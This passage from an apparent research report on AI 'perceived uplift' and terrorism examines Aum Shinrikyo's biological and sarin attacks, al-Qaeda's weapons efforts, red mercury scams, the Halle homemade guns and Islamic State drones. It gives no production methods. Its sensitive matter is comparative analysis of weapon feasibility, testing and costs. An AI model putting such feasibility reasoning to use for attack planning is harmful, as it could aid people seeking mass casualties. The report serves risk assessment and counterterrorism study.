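The two figures measure different things. The database covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so obtaining a crude poison counts as a success, while Righetti's model covers only epidemics. Obtaining a weapon also falls well short of killing people with it.

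The 45% figure is probably too high even as a measure of obtaining weapons, because public records miss many failed and abandoned attempts. If the database contained every success but only one in ten failures, the 318 recorded failures would represent 3,180 real ones, and the true success rate would be under 8%. The total number of attempts would be about 3,440, nearly six times as many as the database records.

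Errors in the other direction are possible too. Police and journalists sometimes describe vague talk as a plot, which adds attempts that were never serious to the totals. States may keep some cases secret, including successes. We can't tell from the totals which errors have the larger effect.

The most serious gap for studying perceived uplift is that nobody can record the people who considered such a weapon and decided against it, whose decisions a belief about AI would have to change. A count of attempts also gives little information about what the attackers expected, so researchers can't use it to distinguish attackers who were confident of success from those who tried despite long odds.

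### The case that terrorists will stick to simple methods

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin make the fullest case against alarm about terrorists' use of generative AI in a 2026 article for *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They accept that terrorists use it and will use it more. But they argue that it makes some existing activities more efficient, mainly propaganda and research on targets, and that there is little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities.

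Terrorists have adopted new communications technology early, from mass-circulation newspapers in the nineteenth century to television and then social media, because terrorism depends on an audience. They have been far less willing to experiment with weapons. When they do innovate with weapons, they tend to find new uses for ordinary objects. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA adapted a cheap Swiss pocket timer for use in its bombs. The timer was sold to remind drivers that their parking was about to run out.

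Officials have repeatedly expected terrorists to use more sophisticated methods than they have. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. In 2009, Barack Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes. Glazzard and colleagues note that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists were learning how much harm they could do with knives and vehicles, and how widely they could spread footage of their attacks by livestreaming them.

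They also give reasons why terrorists might not want to rely on AI. Chatbots make things up, and a group that fears surveillance may be reluctant to type its plans into one. Followers may think less of a movement that lets AI write its messages, particularly a religious movement that values the authority of scholars and scripture. Internet access is also limited in some countries that face severe terrorist threats. Only 13% of people in Chad used the internet in 2025, and fewer than 20% in Mozambique.

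Overestimating the threat diverts money and attention to hypothetical AI-enabled attacks and away from likelier ones. Glazzard and colleagues think hostile states and organised criminals using AI may pose much greater risks than terrorists do. They also worry that public alarm can reinforce itself and push governments into bad decisions.

The historical pattern is strong evidence about what most terrorists will do next year. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a change in beliefs, because we can't tell from past attacks why terrorists have preferred simple weapons. If they prefer them because they are quick and familiar, AI will make little difference. But if they have avoided difficult weapons because they expected to fail, the pattern could weaken once they no longer expect to fail.

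The lack of evidence for new abilities also partly reflects a lack of research. Glazzard and colleagues describe terrorists' use of AI for research and reconnaissance as curiously under-studied. They cite a systematic review of AI and terrorism that found 28 suitable studies, only one of which discussed how terrorists benefit from easier access to information, and only in passing. They explain that a tool can appear to offer something it doesn't deliver, but they focus mainly on what AI really enables. Even if they are right about that, a few people might still waste a year on a weapon because they believed AI could help them build it.

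### A few atypical attackers

Even if Glazzard and colleagues are right about nearly every terrorist, the total risk could still depend on the few exceptions. In the figures used earlier, a simple attack causes 2.5 expected deaths, and an attempt to start an epidemic by a randomly chosen person in the least qualified group of Righetti's model causes about 165. If 98 out of 100 attackers choose the simple attack and the other two try to start an epidemic, the 98 cause 245 expected deaths and the two cause about 330, which is more than half of the total.

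The reviewers of Righetti's report, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, mostly accepted this kind of reasoning. Their median estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf was 0.1% without the AI capabilities in his scenario and 0.6% with them. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000, although the range for the second figure ran from 550 to 250,000. Expected deaths are in the thousands even at the lower rate, at which such an epidemic would probably not happen in a century.

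The argument depends heavily on the figure of 165, which would be far too high for people drawn in by false confidence in AI if nearly all of them couldn't do the work. The same reasoning could also justify too much, because almost any tiny probability can outweigh every ordinary attack if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. Glazzard and colleagues are right that security agencies can't spend their budgets that way.

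Atypical attackers also strengthen the case for studying perceived uplift only if their beliefs about AI would change what they do. Some would pursue an extraordinary weapon whatever they thought of chatbots. The ones who matter most are the capable people, mentioned earlier, who have held back because they expect to fail, and surveys are unlikely to find enough of them to study.

### Attackers who want to belong

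This report's earlier calculations assumed an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible. The political scientist Max Abrahms disputes even the milder assumption that terrorists mainly pursue political aims. In his 2008 *International Security* article "What Terrorists Really Want", he argues that many people join terrorist groups for the company of other members, and that groups often act as if staying together mattered more than winning.

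He bases this on behaviour that is hard to explain otherwise. Terrorist groups rarely get the political concessions they demand, yet they keep attacking civilians. Some reject compromises that would give them much of what they say they want. Others fight rivals who share their cause, or take up a new cause when the old one is gone. Many recruits had a friend or relative in the group before they joined and knew little about its politics.

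If Abrahms is right, the belief that AI makes attacks more effective should attract fewer people than it would if attackers sought to maximise harm. Someone who joined for comradeship has little reason to care about a better chance of success, and a long secret project offers less company than most of a militant group's activities. Groups might still take up AI for reasons unrelated to results, for instance because members enjoy using it to make propaganda together.

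His argument also weakens the earlier result that a false belief can only lower expected deaths or leave them unchanged. That result assumed the attacker would otherwise choose the option with the most expected deaths, but an attacker with other priorities may not. Suppose someone plans an attack with a 50% chance of killing one person, or 0.5 expected deaths, because that is what their friends do. Excitement about AI then leads the group to attempt the ambitious attack instead, which has a true success rate of 0.01% and would kill 10,000 people if it worked. Expected deaths rise from 0.5 to one, whereas switching to the ambitious attack lowered them from 2.5 to one for the maximiser in the earlier example.

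A group that values the shared project may also be slow to abandon it. Members who enjoy the secrecy and sense of purpose may carry on for years despite repeated failures that would give those who only wanted results reason to stop.

Abrahms's theory works best for ordinary members of organised groups, but leaders usually choose the weapons, and they may think strategically even if their followers don't. The theory fits people who plan alone less well, though some of them may be seeking the approval of an online community. It also describes terrorists in general, whereas perceived uplift would attract some more than others. Someone who begins a project because AI seems to make success likely must care at least somewhat about success. New entrants may therefore be closer than the average terrorist to the calculating attacker assumed in risk models.

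## Aum Shinrikyo's investment in advanced weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group and an exception to terrorists' conservatism about weapons, repeatedly tried to kill people with biological weapons between 1990 and 1995, apparently without harming anyone. It also killed more than 20 people with the nerve agent sarin. This was long before chatbots existed, but Aum's leaders believed that science would give them weapons far beyond their real abilities. They acted on that belief for years, so we can follow how it affected their spending, the risks they took and the weapons they chose.

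The best evidence about the leaders' thinking comes from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues. They interviewed key members, some of them on death row, for a 2011 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, describes their findings on the biological programme. The man who ran that programme declined to meet Danzig's team, and those who talked were recalling events from well over a decade earlier.

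### A religion that recruited scientists

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind yoga teacher, founded the group in Tokyo in 1984. By 1985 he was predicting an apocalypse that he and his followers could prevent. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *オウム真理教とは* ("What Is Aum Shinrikyo?"), describes how the group's founder, Shoko Asahara, mixed the supernatural with science. He claimed to levitate, but he also lectured at university festivals on how well his teaching fitted with science, which attracted science and engineering students. By March 1995 the group had about 11,400 members and 34 branches and training centres in Japan.

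Investigators for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that many of these followers had good degrees. Their staff statement, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), lists physicists, a heart specialist and a former researcher at Japan's space agency. The group's chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, reportedly joined because the group had better laboratories than his university. Japanese officials put the group's assets at more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Followers handed over their savings and homes. The group also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, and sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 a bottle.

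Asahara had some reason for confidence, since few violent groups have had so much money or so many graduates. But the graduates' expertise did not always match the work. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological programme, had trained as a virologist, but the programme depended on bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's view that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" that Endo lacked. A leader with no scientific training could easily have mistaken Endo's background for the right expertise.

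### An election defeat and a biological programme

Aum carried out its first killings without advanced weapons. In 1989 members murdered a follower who wanted to leave. They then murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, and also killed his wife and one-year-old son.

The group turned to weapons of mass destruction after it lost an election. In early 1990 Asahara and 24 senior members ran for parliament in a campaign that cost millions of dollars, and all of them lost. According to the Ministry of Justice, Asahara protected his authority by telling followers that the government and the media had conspired against them. That April he told senior members that the group would arm itself.

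Aum Shinrikyo began with botulinum toxin, which a disciple had suggested when Asahara asked his followers to name the most potent poison. He seems to have chosen it for its power, without much thought about whether they could make it.

Little in the group's own experience suggested that it had succeeded. Bleek reports that the product had no clear effect on mice, and that a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not get sick. In 1990 the group released large amounts anyway, near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice.

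Later that year, police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The group then expected a raid and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. It resumed the biological work in 1992, this time with anthrax, which it released in and around Tokyo in 1993. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, and some pets and birds reportedly died, but again no people seem to have been harmed. Police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack in 1995. After the anthrax releases, the group went back to botulinum toxin, which failed again.

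The anthrax Aum released was a harmless vaccine strain, and analysts disagree about why the group used it. Some think it obtained the wrong strain by mistake, while others suspect a trial run or sabotage by a member. Two key members told Danzig's team that the group knew the strain was harmless and planned to make it lethal, though Bleek considers that almost certainly beyond the group's abilities. Overconfidence explains the release well if the members were right, but much less if it was a trial run.

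It is also unclear why the members were careless. Several breathed in the material while making or releasing it. They may have trusted their precautions too much or privately doubted that the material was dangerous. If it had been as deadly as Asahara wanted, these accidents would probably have killed some of them.

Bleek describes the failure as overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it, so the group would probably still have failed if it had corrected its first mistake. A would-be attacker who thinks that AI has solved the hardest part of a project may be in a similar position, because good advice about one step can justify more confidence in that step while leaving the chance of finishing close to zero.

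### Uranium, lasers and earthquake machines

While the biological programme was failing, Aum also pursued weapons that were still further out of reach. Members were fascinated by plasma guns that could atomise a human body and by mirrors several miles wide that would float in space and reflect the sun's rays. Some projects went beyond talk:

| Aim | What members did |
|---|---|
| A machine to cause earthquakes | Visited an archive in Serbia to study the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers |
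| A nuclear weapon | Bought a 500,000-acre sheep farm in Australia for about $400,000, and eight mining leases for about $4,700 each, hoping to find uranium |
| A laser weapon | Apparently questioned a laser physicist in Moscow, and allegedly broke into a laboratory of the Japanese electronics company NEC |
| Rifles | Planned to make as many as 1,000 copies of a Soviet model, a project that police said involved more than 100 members |

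In *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?*, a news article reposted by the Cult Education Institute, former member Naruto Noda recalls that Asahara was clearly serious about getting a nuclear weapon in 1993. Police later seized notes belonging to Kiyohide Hayakawa, who bought most of the group's military equipment. The notes included a question about how much a nuclear warhead costs, followed by several prices. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not establish whether Hayakawa had ever discussed the matter with a seller.

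The Australian land and leases together cost about $438,000, less than 0.05% of the group's assets. Aum could easily afford a project that might have ruined a poorer group. Its senior members' time was probably scarcer than its money. Hayakawa spent 180 days in Russia on 21 trips between 1992 and 1995. In 1993 Asahara took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire on what he called a medical mission, hoping to bring back the Ebola virus. According to a reader's notes on *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2021), the programme failed partly because leaders interrupted the main project to pursue Ebola and lasers.

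Asahara took many ideas from science fiction, and senior members competed for his approval by pitching ever stranger technologies, according to *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons*, an article in the newsletter Laser Wars. A modest, realistic plan has little chance against an exciting one in a group like that.

### Sarin

Aum's confidence in chemistry was better founded than its confidence in biology. The group had a trained organic chemist, Tsuchiya, and Danzig argues that someone with the right training can follow established instructions more easily in chemistry than in biology. Aum was already building chemical facilities in 1990, and Bleek writes that it pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones before chemical weapons finally replaced the biological ones. The Ministry of Justice's *地下鉄サリン事件* ("The Subway Sarin Attack") dates Asahara's order to develop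 sarin to 1993.

His ambitions still far exceeded the group's abilities. He told followers that they would have to release 70 tonnes of sarin over Tokyo, and they built a large plant and bought a Soviet military helicopter to carry out the plan. An accident shut down the plant in the summer of 1994, and that autumn the group tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers.

Aum Shinrikyo's first known attempt to kill with sarin, in March 1994, harmed the attackers. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that members tried to assassinate the leader of a rival religious group, but their equipment malfunctioned and contaminated them.

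Aum tried again three months later. It was fighting a lawsuit over land in the city of Matsumoto and expected to lose, so Asahara ordered an attack on the judges. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin near the judges' housing. According to the Ministry of Justice's *松本サリン事件* ("The Matsumoto Sarin Attack"), the attack killed eight people and injured about 140. Older accounts give seven deaths because the eighth victim died in 2008.

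Over the following winter, members used another nerve agent, VX, against individuals. Bleek writes that the group's assassination attempts with chemicals other than sarin consistently failed, but the Ministry of Justice lists one VX murder, in December 1994.

From January 1995 the Japanese media reported that Aum might be behind several crimes and that the police were making progress. Asahara expected a raid and ordered an attack on the Tokyo subway to prevent it. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on five trains, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800. A fourteenth victim died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness.

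The attack was a disaster for the city, but it failed in its immediate purpose. Police raided the group's buildings within 48 hours and arrested Asahara that May. Japan executed him and 12 followers in July 2018. A database that counts an attempt as successful only when it achieves its aim would record Aum's deadliest attack as a failure and badly understate the harm.

A glossary published with Bleek's article counts six biological and 12 chemical attacks between 1990 and 1995. According to the ministry's list, only three of these attacks killed anyone, and all three were chemical: the Matsumoto attack, the subway attack and the VX murder.

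### Why failure did not end the effort

In the experiments described earlier, failure often lowered people's confidence, but Aum kept going for about four years between its first biological release and its first deaths from sarin. It did so partly because Asahara did not hear the truth about the results. According to Global Security Newswire, senior members ran the weapons programmes themselves, even driving the trucks, and often exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please him.

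The group's structure made this worse. Asahara alone decided who was promoted, so a member who brought bad news risked his standing, and perhaps his life, since the group had already killed a follower for trying to leave. Most of the inner circle had taken part in crimes and could not easily leave.

Aum's secrecy kept out anyone who might have corrected its members. The group avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace its purchases. A leader in Asahara's position could now check a subordinate's claims with a chatbot, which might expose some exaggerations, but he would still depend on his subordinates to report their results honestly.

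The group also faced few consequences for its failures. Nobody noticed the 1990 releases, and the police did not connect the foul smell in 1993 with a weapon. Danzig's team called the authorities' pursuit of the group "remarkably lax", and Japan's laws gave religious organisations strong protection. Bleek thinks that the lack of consequences emboldened Aum. The group could try again after a botched biological attack because it did not bring the police at once, as a botched shooting would have.

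Asahara could also explain setbacks without giving up his beliefs. He had blamed the election defeat on a conspiracy, and he eventually explained the biological failures similarly. Fumihiro Joyu, a former senior member whom Danzig interviewed in 2008, said Asahara concluded that the United States had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from weapons that might work better. Bleek doubts that American officials were so cunning. If Joyu remembered correctly, though, Asahara eventually lost faith in biological weapons and thought that his enemies' warnings had helped convince him they would work.

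He may not have lost faith completely. In March 1995, shortly before the sarin attack, the group planned to release botulinum toxin at a Tokyo subway station. The attempt failed because a member chose not to load the devices.

Fear of the police interrupted Aum's weapons work more effectively than failure did. In 1990, the group dismantled its facilities because of arrests that had nothing to do with weapons. Danzig's team found that occasional police action caused Aum to shelve its programmes several times, and Danzig named paranoia as an important disruptive factor. By 1995 the group had a working weapon, and the same fear led it to attack, because Asahara believed that a raid was close and that an attack could stop it.

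### Wasted effort or dangerous persistence

Aum's history supports two opposite views of false confidence. One is that false confidence saved lives by keeping a rich and murderous group busy with weapons it could not master. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes from the group's failure that deadly bioterrorism may be far harder than often claimed. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), notes that Aum had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars but killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed subway. In 2016, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, more than twice the 22 deaths from Aum's two sarin attacks combined.

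The comparison with Florida is imperfect because guns are much harder to obtain in Japan, which is presumably why Aum set out to make its own. A mass shooting in 1990 would also probably have led the police straight to the group, so Aum might have managed only one. Asahara may not have wanted even that, since he was trying to bring about the end of the world and an ordinary massacre may not have seemed grand enough. If Aum would not have carried out a shooting anyway, its focus on advanced weapons did not save lives by diverting it from guns.

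The other view is that the same confidence held the group together until it had a weapon that could kill. Danzig found it "striking that they kept coming back to this", and Bleek warns that a failed attack may be a sign of a more successful one to come. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, points out that Aum's interest in weapons involved a great deal of fantasy, but that the group was ready to use whatever it managed to make. A realistic leader might have abandoned unconventional weapons in 1990, which would have prevented the deaths in Matsumoto and on the subway.

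The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate two of the leaders' beliefs. Their faith in biological weapons appears to have led to almost nothing but waste. The biological programme caused no known casualties and took up years of Endo's work. Because the chemical programme had begun at about the same time, the group did not need the biological failures to arrive at sarin, and might have made it sooner without them. The leaders' broader faith that science would give them a weapon that could kill large numbers of people was much more dangerous, because it led them to pay for several programmes at once, one of which was within their reach. Aum could afford for most of its projects to fail, whereas a lone attacker with modest savings might spend everything on one mistaken choice.

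The death count also understates the risk the group created. The real odds are unknown, but suppose the subway attack had a 95% chance of killing 14 people and a 5% chance of killing 1,000. Its expected toll would have been about 63 deaths, more than in the Orlando shooting. Danzig made a similar point when he compared the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

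That reasoning applies much better to sarin than to the biological programme. If the group never had a dangerous strain, its releases had almost no chance of killing thousands, however often it repeated them. By the earlier calculation on switching weapons, Aum's true chance of success was probably below the break-even point for its biological weapons but not for sarin.

### The limits of one unusual group

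Aum shows that a group with money and trained scientists can be badly wrong about a weapon for years, even after failing with it, but we can't infer from one case how often this happens. We know so much about Aum because it killed people in public. Groups that tried a difficult weapon, failed and gave up would have left far fewer records, so Aum was probably more persistent than most.

Several of the things that kept Aum investing in advanced weapons are rare. A lone novice with a chatbot does not have a billion dollars, a hierarchy of frightened subordinates or legal protection as a religion. He would see his own failures directly and run out of money much sooner, but he might have nobody to talk him out of the project.

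Reader describes how many American officials and scholars saw the subway attack as the start of a new era of terrorism. In July 1995 the US State Department's counterterrorism coordinator predicted that such attacks were likely to happen again and again. A minority disagreed, including the political scientist David Rapoport, who argued in 1999 that the new focus on unconventional weapons was a mistake and a waste of money. Aum's biological weapons had harmed nobody, but they helped persuade the US government to spend heavily on defences against chemical and biological attacks. Specialists still debate whether this spending led it to underestimate conventional terrorism before September 2001.

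## Al-Qaeda's weapons programmes and other cases of belief in a new weapon

Aum Shinrikyo took its ideas about weapons from science fiction and its own followers, but al-Qaeda seems to have taken at least one from its enemies. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, who had been reading about chemical and biological weapons, sent a message to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. He said they had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

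We know about the message because Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, was looking for a replacement computer in Kabul in late 2001. He paid $1,100 for two machines stolen from an al-Qaeda office the night before the city fell. ArtsJournal (2004), summarising Cullison's later article in The Atlantic, reports that Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop, which held nearly 1,000 documents. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the Journal said that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic.

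*Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes the message at length. Zawahiri considered biological weapons as destructive as nuclear ones and very hard to defend against, but he did not conclude that he could make them himself. He thought finding a specialist was the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed. In Bandura's terms, he had a high outcome expectation and a low efficacy expectation. That combination should discourage a person acting alone, but the leader of an organisation can recruit someone to do the work.

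Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warnings Zawahiri had in mind included one from William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. This was a great exaggeration. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar allegedly turned up in Afghanistan after the US invasion.

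Al-Qaeda had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway. The message therefore does not prove that American warnings created that interest. The warnings, like those about AI today, reached some people who were already looking for a weapon. They probably did more to make biological weapons seem feasible than to give anyone a motive.

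### What the belief led al-Qaeda to do

Atif and Zawahiri began a chemical and biological programme in May 1999 and named it al-Zabadi, or "yogurt". Its budget was $2,000 to $4,000, while Aum had paid at least 100 times as much for its Australian sheep farm. An early attempt to make a nerve agent went badly, and after several months Zawahiri considered it a waste of effort and money.

Zawahiri also looked for a specialist. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council, agreed to help and travelled to Europe for supplies. He reported in letters that he had failed to get either a dangerous strain of anthrax or a vaccine, and he complained about the lack of money. He was apparently unwilling to do any laboratory work himself. Zawahiri, unhappy with his results and attitude, dropped him in 2000.

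His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. Sufaat spent several months of 2001 trying to grow anthrax in Kandahar, until the US invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the microbiologist he approached refused to help. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001.

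Accounts differ on how far al-Qaeda's weapons work got. In February 2002, after US forces had examined more than 110 sites in Afghanistan, their commander said they had found no evidence that the group had made a chemical or biological weapon. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the biological programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought before the war. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had grown the agent it wanted, but questioned their reliability. *Does Intent Equal Capability?* (Salama and Hansell, 2005) considered most public reports about al-Qaeda and CBRN materials uncorroborated and largely speculative. It found that the group had researched chemical agents but had been unable to turn them into weapons.

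Accounts of the nuclear effort conflict even more. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and that a test showed it was genuine. Yet *Reevaluating Al-Qa`ida's Weapons of Mass Destruction Capabilities*, a CTC Sentinel article, finds no evidence that the group's quest for nuclear weapons went beyond talk. Al-Qaeda may well have bought radioactive waste that was useless for a bomb. If the reported price is correct, that purchase cost at least 375 times the initial budget for al-Zabadi.

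Public statements by al-Qaeda's leaders are poor evidence of what they believed. Zawahiri told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir that anyone with $30 million could buy a suitcase-sized nuclear bomb from a disgruntled Russian scientist. In November 2001 bin Laden told Mir that al-Qaeda already had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes a manuscript in which a purported member of al-Qaeda's leadership council wrote that the group at first saw such weapons mainly as a deterrent. False claims about these weapons could also deter enemies, so both men had reason to exaggerate.

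The al-Zabadi programme diverted little from al-Qaeda's other plans. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the group about $400,000 to $500,000, at least 100 times the programme's initial budget, and killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners. But the hope of a bigger weapon may have prevented one later attack. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center that Zawahiri called off a relatively easy attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better". No such attack followed. This is the clearest sign in al-Qaeda's history that ambition for a bigger weapon could save lives, although Zawahiri's reasons are largely inferred.

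American fear of al-Qaeda's weapons may have led to far more deaths than the weapons did. In October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people in the United States. The FBI eventually blamed a US government scientist, but at first the letters seemed to show that terrorists had biological weapons. US officials also learned that bin Laden had met a retired Pakistani nuclear scientist who sketched a bomb for him. These fears contributed to the decision to invade Iraq in 2003, in the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians. The US government had other reasons for the war, so we can't say how many of those deaths were due to the fear of al-Qaeda's weapons.

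The war also gave al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch a chance to try a chemical weapon. It obtained chlorine and added it to its bombs from late 2006 to mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, recalled that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not.

### Red mercury

People have also tried to buy a weapons material that, unlike the weapons al-Qaeda chose, does not exist. Since the late 1980s, swindlers have offered buyers "red mercury", supposedly a secret ingredient of nuclear weapons. Every sample described in the public scientific literature has been a common substance of no use to a weapons maker. The story probably began as a hoax, and news reports spread it. Once people started trying to buy red mercury, sellers changed their description of it to match what each customer wanted.

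Secrecy makes the claim hard to disprove. Governments do not publish full details of their nuclear weapons, so a buyer can take an official denial as a sign that they are hiding something. If a sample does nothing, the buyer can conclude that this seller cheated and still believe that the next one may have the real thing.

The Islamic State was among the groups that looked for red mercury, according to *ISIS' Hunt for WMDs*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies notice about the journalist C.J. Chivers's reporting. The International Business Times, citing a New York Times report, says the group was willing to pay up to $4 million, partly because it thought other jihadists had already found some. That money could have bought thousands of rifles, but nobody has shown that the group spent it, so we don't know how much the belief cost the group.

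An undercover newspaper investigation led police in London to arrest three men in 2004 on suspicion of trying to obtain red mercury for a bomb. Prosecutors told the jury that it didn't matter whether the substance existed, because the men had meant to do harm. The jury acquitted all three, who had spent almost two years in jail awaiting the verdict. The trial cost nearly £1 million, according to *Three cleared of plotting dirty bomb* (2006), a news report reposted by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association.

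The known deaths are linked to attempts to get rich, not to attacks. Many poor Zimbabweans believed that old bombs and landmines contained red mercury, and the Washington Examiner's *Blast at sorcerer's house caused by explosives* gives a rumoured price of up to $300,000 a kilogram. In January 2013 an explosion at a traditional healer's house near Harare killed five people, including a seven-month-old baby. NewsDay's *Risking lives for nonexistent red mercury* (2013) reports that police thought the most likely cause was an attempt to extract red mercury from a bomb, though a survivor spoke of an exorcism. The rumour persisted, and NewsDay's *Landmine red mercury a myth* (2017) reports that the mine-clearance charity HALO Trust was still warning villagers not to dig up landmines and open them.

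### A joke about a hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the American magazine Seven Days published a spoof guide to building a hydrogen bomb at home. The US government was then trying to stop another magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how such bombs work. The spoof advised readers to enrich uranium by whirling a bucket around their heads on a rope. It later circulated on the internet.

In May 2002 FBI agents arrested José Padilla, an American, when he landed in Chicago. The government accused him of planning a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Harmouch writes that al-Qaeda had given him this task, but an account US officials released in 2004 suggests the idea was more his own. Padilla and a companion had proposed a nuclear bomb to Abu Zubaydah, a militant close to al-Qaeda's leaders, after reading online about how to build one. A Senate investigation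 later found that they had read the spoof.

Zubaydah doubted that the two men could do it. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September 11 attacks, doubted even the dirty bomb and told them to blow up apartment buildings instead. Their false belief therefore lasted only until more experienced people heard the plan and steered them towards something more practical. Had nobody corrected them, they might have wasted more time on their original plan, which would have been less dangerous to others than the apartment plan.

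We can't be sure that Padilla ever believed the bomb would work. A CIA officer wrote that Padilla had admitted proposing it because he wanted to leave Afghanistan and thought al-Qaeda would pay for something spectacular. His alleged companion, Binyam Mohamed, said he had told interrogators about the article as an obvious joke and they took it seriously, which would mean that the interrogators were the ones with the false belief.

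No attack took place, but the United States held Padilla in military custody for more than three years. A civilian court convicted him of terrorism offences in 2007, on charges that did not mention a dirty bomb. Mohamed spent nearly seven years in detention and said that his captors tortured him during that time. He went free after the United States dropped its charges.

### Homemade guns in Halle

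On 9 October 2019, Yom Kippur, a far-right extremist tried to break into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, while about 50 people were praying inside. He carried guns he had built. In documents he posted online, he wrote that one of his aims was to prove that improvised weapons were viable. Enthusiasts had been sharing designs for homemade guns online for years, and such guns were appealing in a country with strict gun laws.

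The synagogue door held, and he shot dead a woman walking past and then a man in a nearby kebab shop. He seriously wounded two more people as he fled. His guns jammed repeatedly, which saved several people he had aimed at. He broadcast the attack live, and viewers heard him curse his weapons and call himself a loser. A court sentenced him to life in prison in December 2020.

His belief in the guns may have raised or lowered the death toll, depending on what he would have done without it. He would probably have killed more people with factory-made guns, but he might not have been able to get any. He could have used a knife or a car instead, or he might have stayed at home, in which case the belief led to two deaths. His documents lend some support to this last possibility, because one aim of the attack was to demonstrate the guns. They also suggest he knew that other people doubted such weapons,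 since he wanted to prove that they worked.

### The Islamic State's drones

The Islamic State tried to obtain red mercury, but it was right that small commercial drones would be useful. By August 2014 it was using them to film enemy bases in Syria. Over the next two years its members learned to fly, repair and modify them, and then began to arm them. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq and wounded two French special forces soldiers.

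The group soon moved on to dropping small explosives during the battle for Mosul. In early 2017 it claimed in its propaganda to have killed or wounded 39 Iraqi soldiers with drones in a single week. Its enemies also took the drones seriously. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, said that the Iraqi advance nearly stopped during one 24-hour period when about 70 drones were in the air. Don Rassler, a researcher at the Combating Terrorism Center, estimated that the group carried out 60 to 100 drone bombings a month when the bombings peaked in 2017.

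Car bombs and gunfire still killed far more people than drones did. The drones were valuable mainly because they let a force without aircraft watch its enemies, harass them from above and film the results. Drone attacks had fallen sharply by late 2017, as the group lost territory and its opponents got better at jamming the drones and shooting them down.

### Why testing mattered more than price

The drones were cheap, but so were several of the failures:

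| Case | Cost | Testing beforehand | When a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda's biological programme | $2,000 to $4,000 at first, shared with chemical work | Very difficult | After months or years |
| Red mercury | Up to $4 million reportedly on offer | No meaningful test | Perhaps never |
| Hydrogen-bomb spoof | Almost nothing | Impossible in practice | When someone with experience heard the plan |
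| Homemade guns in Halle | Probably modest | Possible, but risky to do in secret | Within seconds, during the attack |
| Islamic State drones | Often under $2,000 each | Easy | Within minutes |

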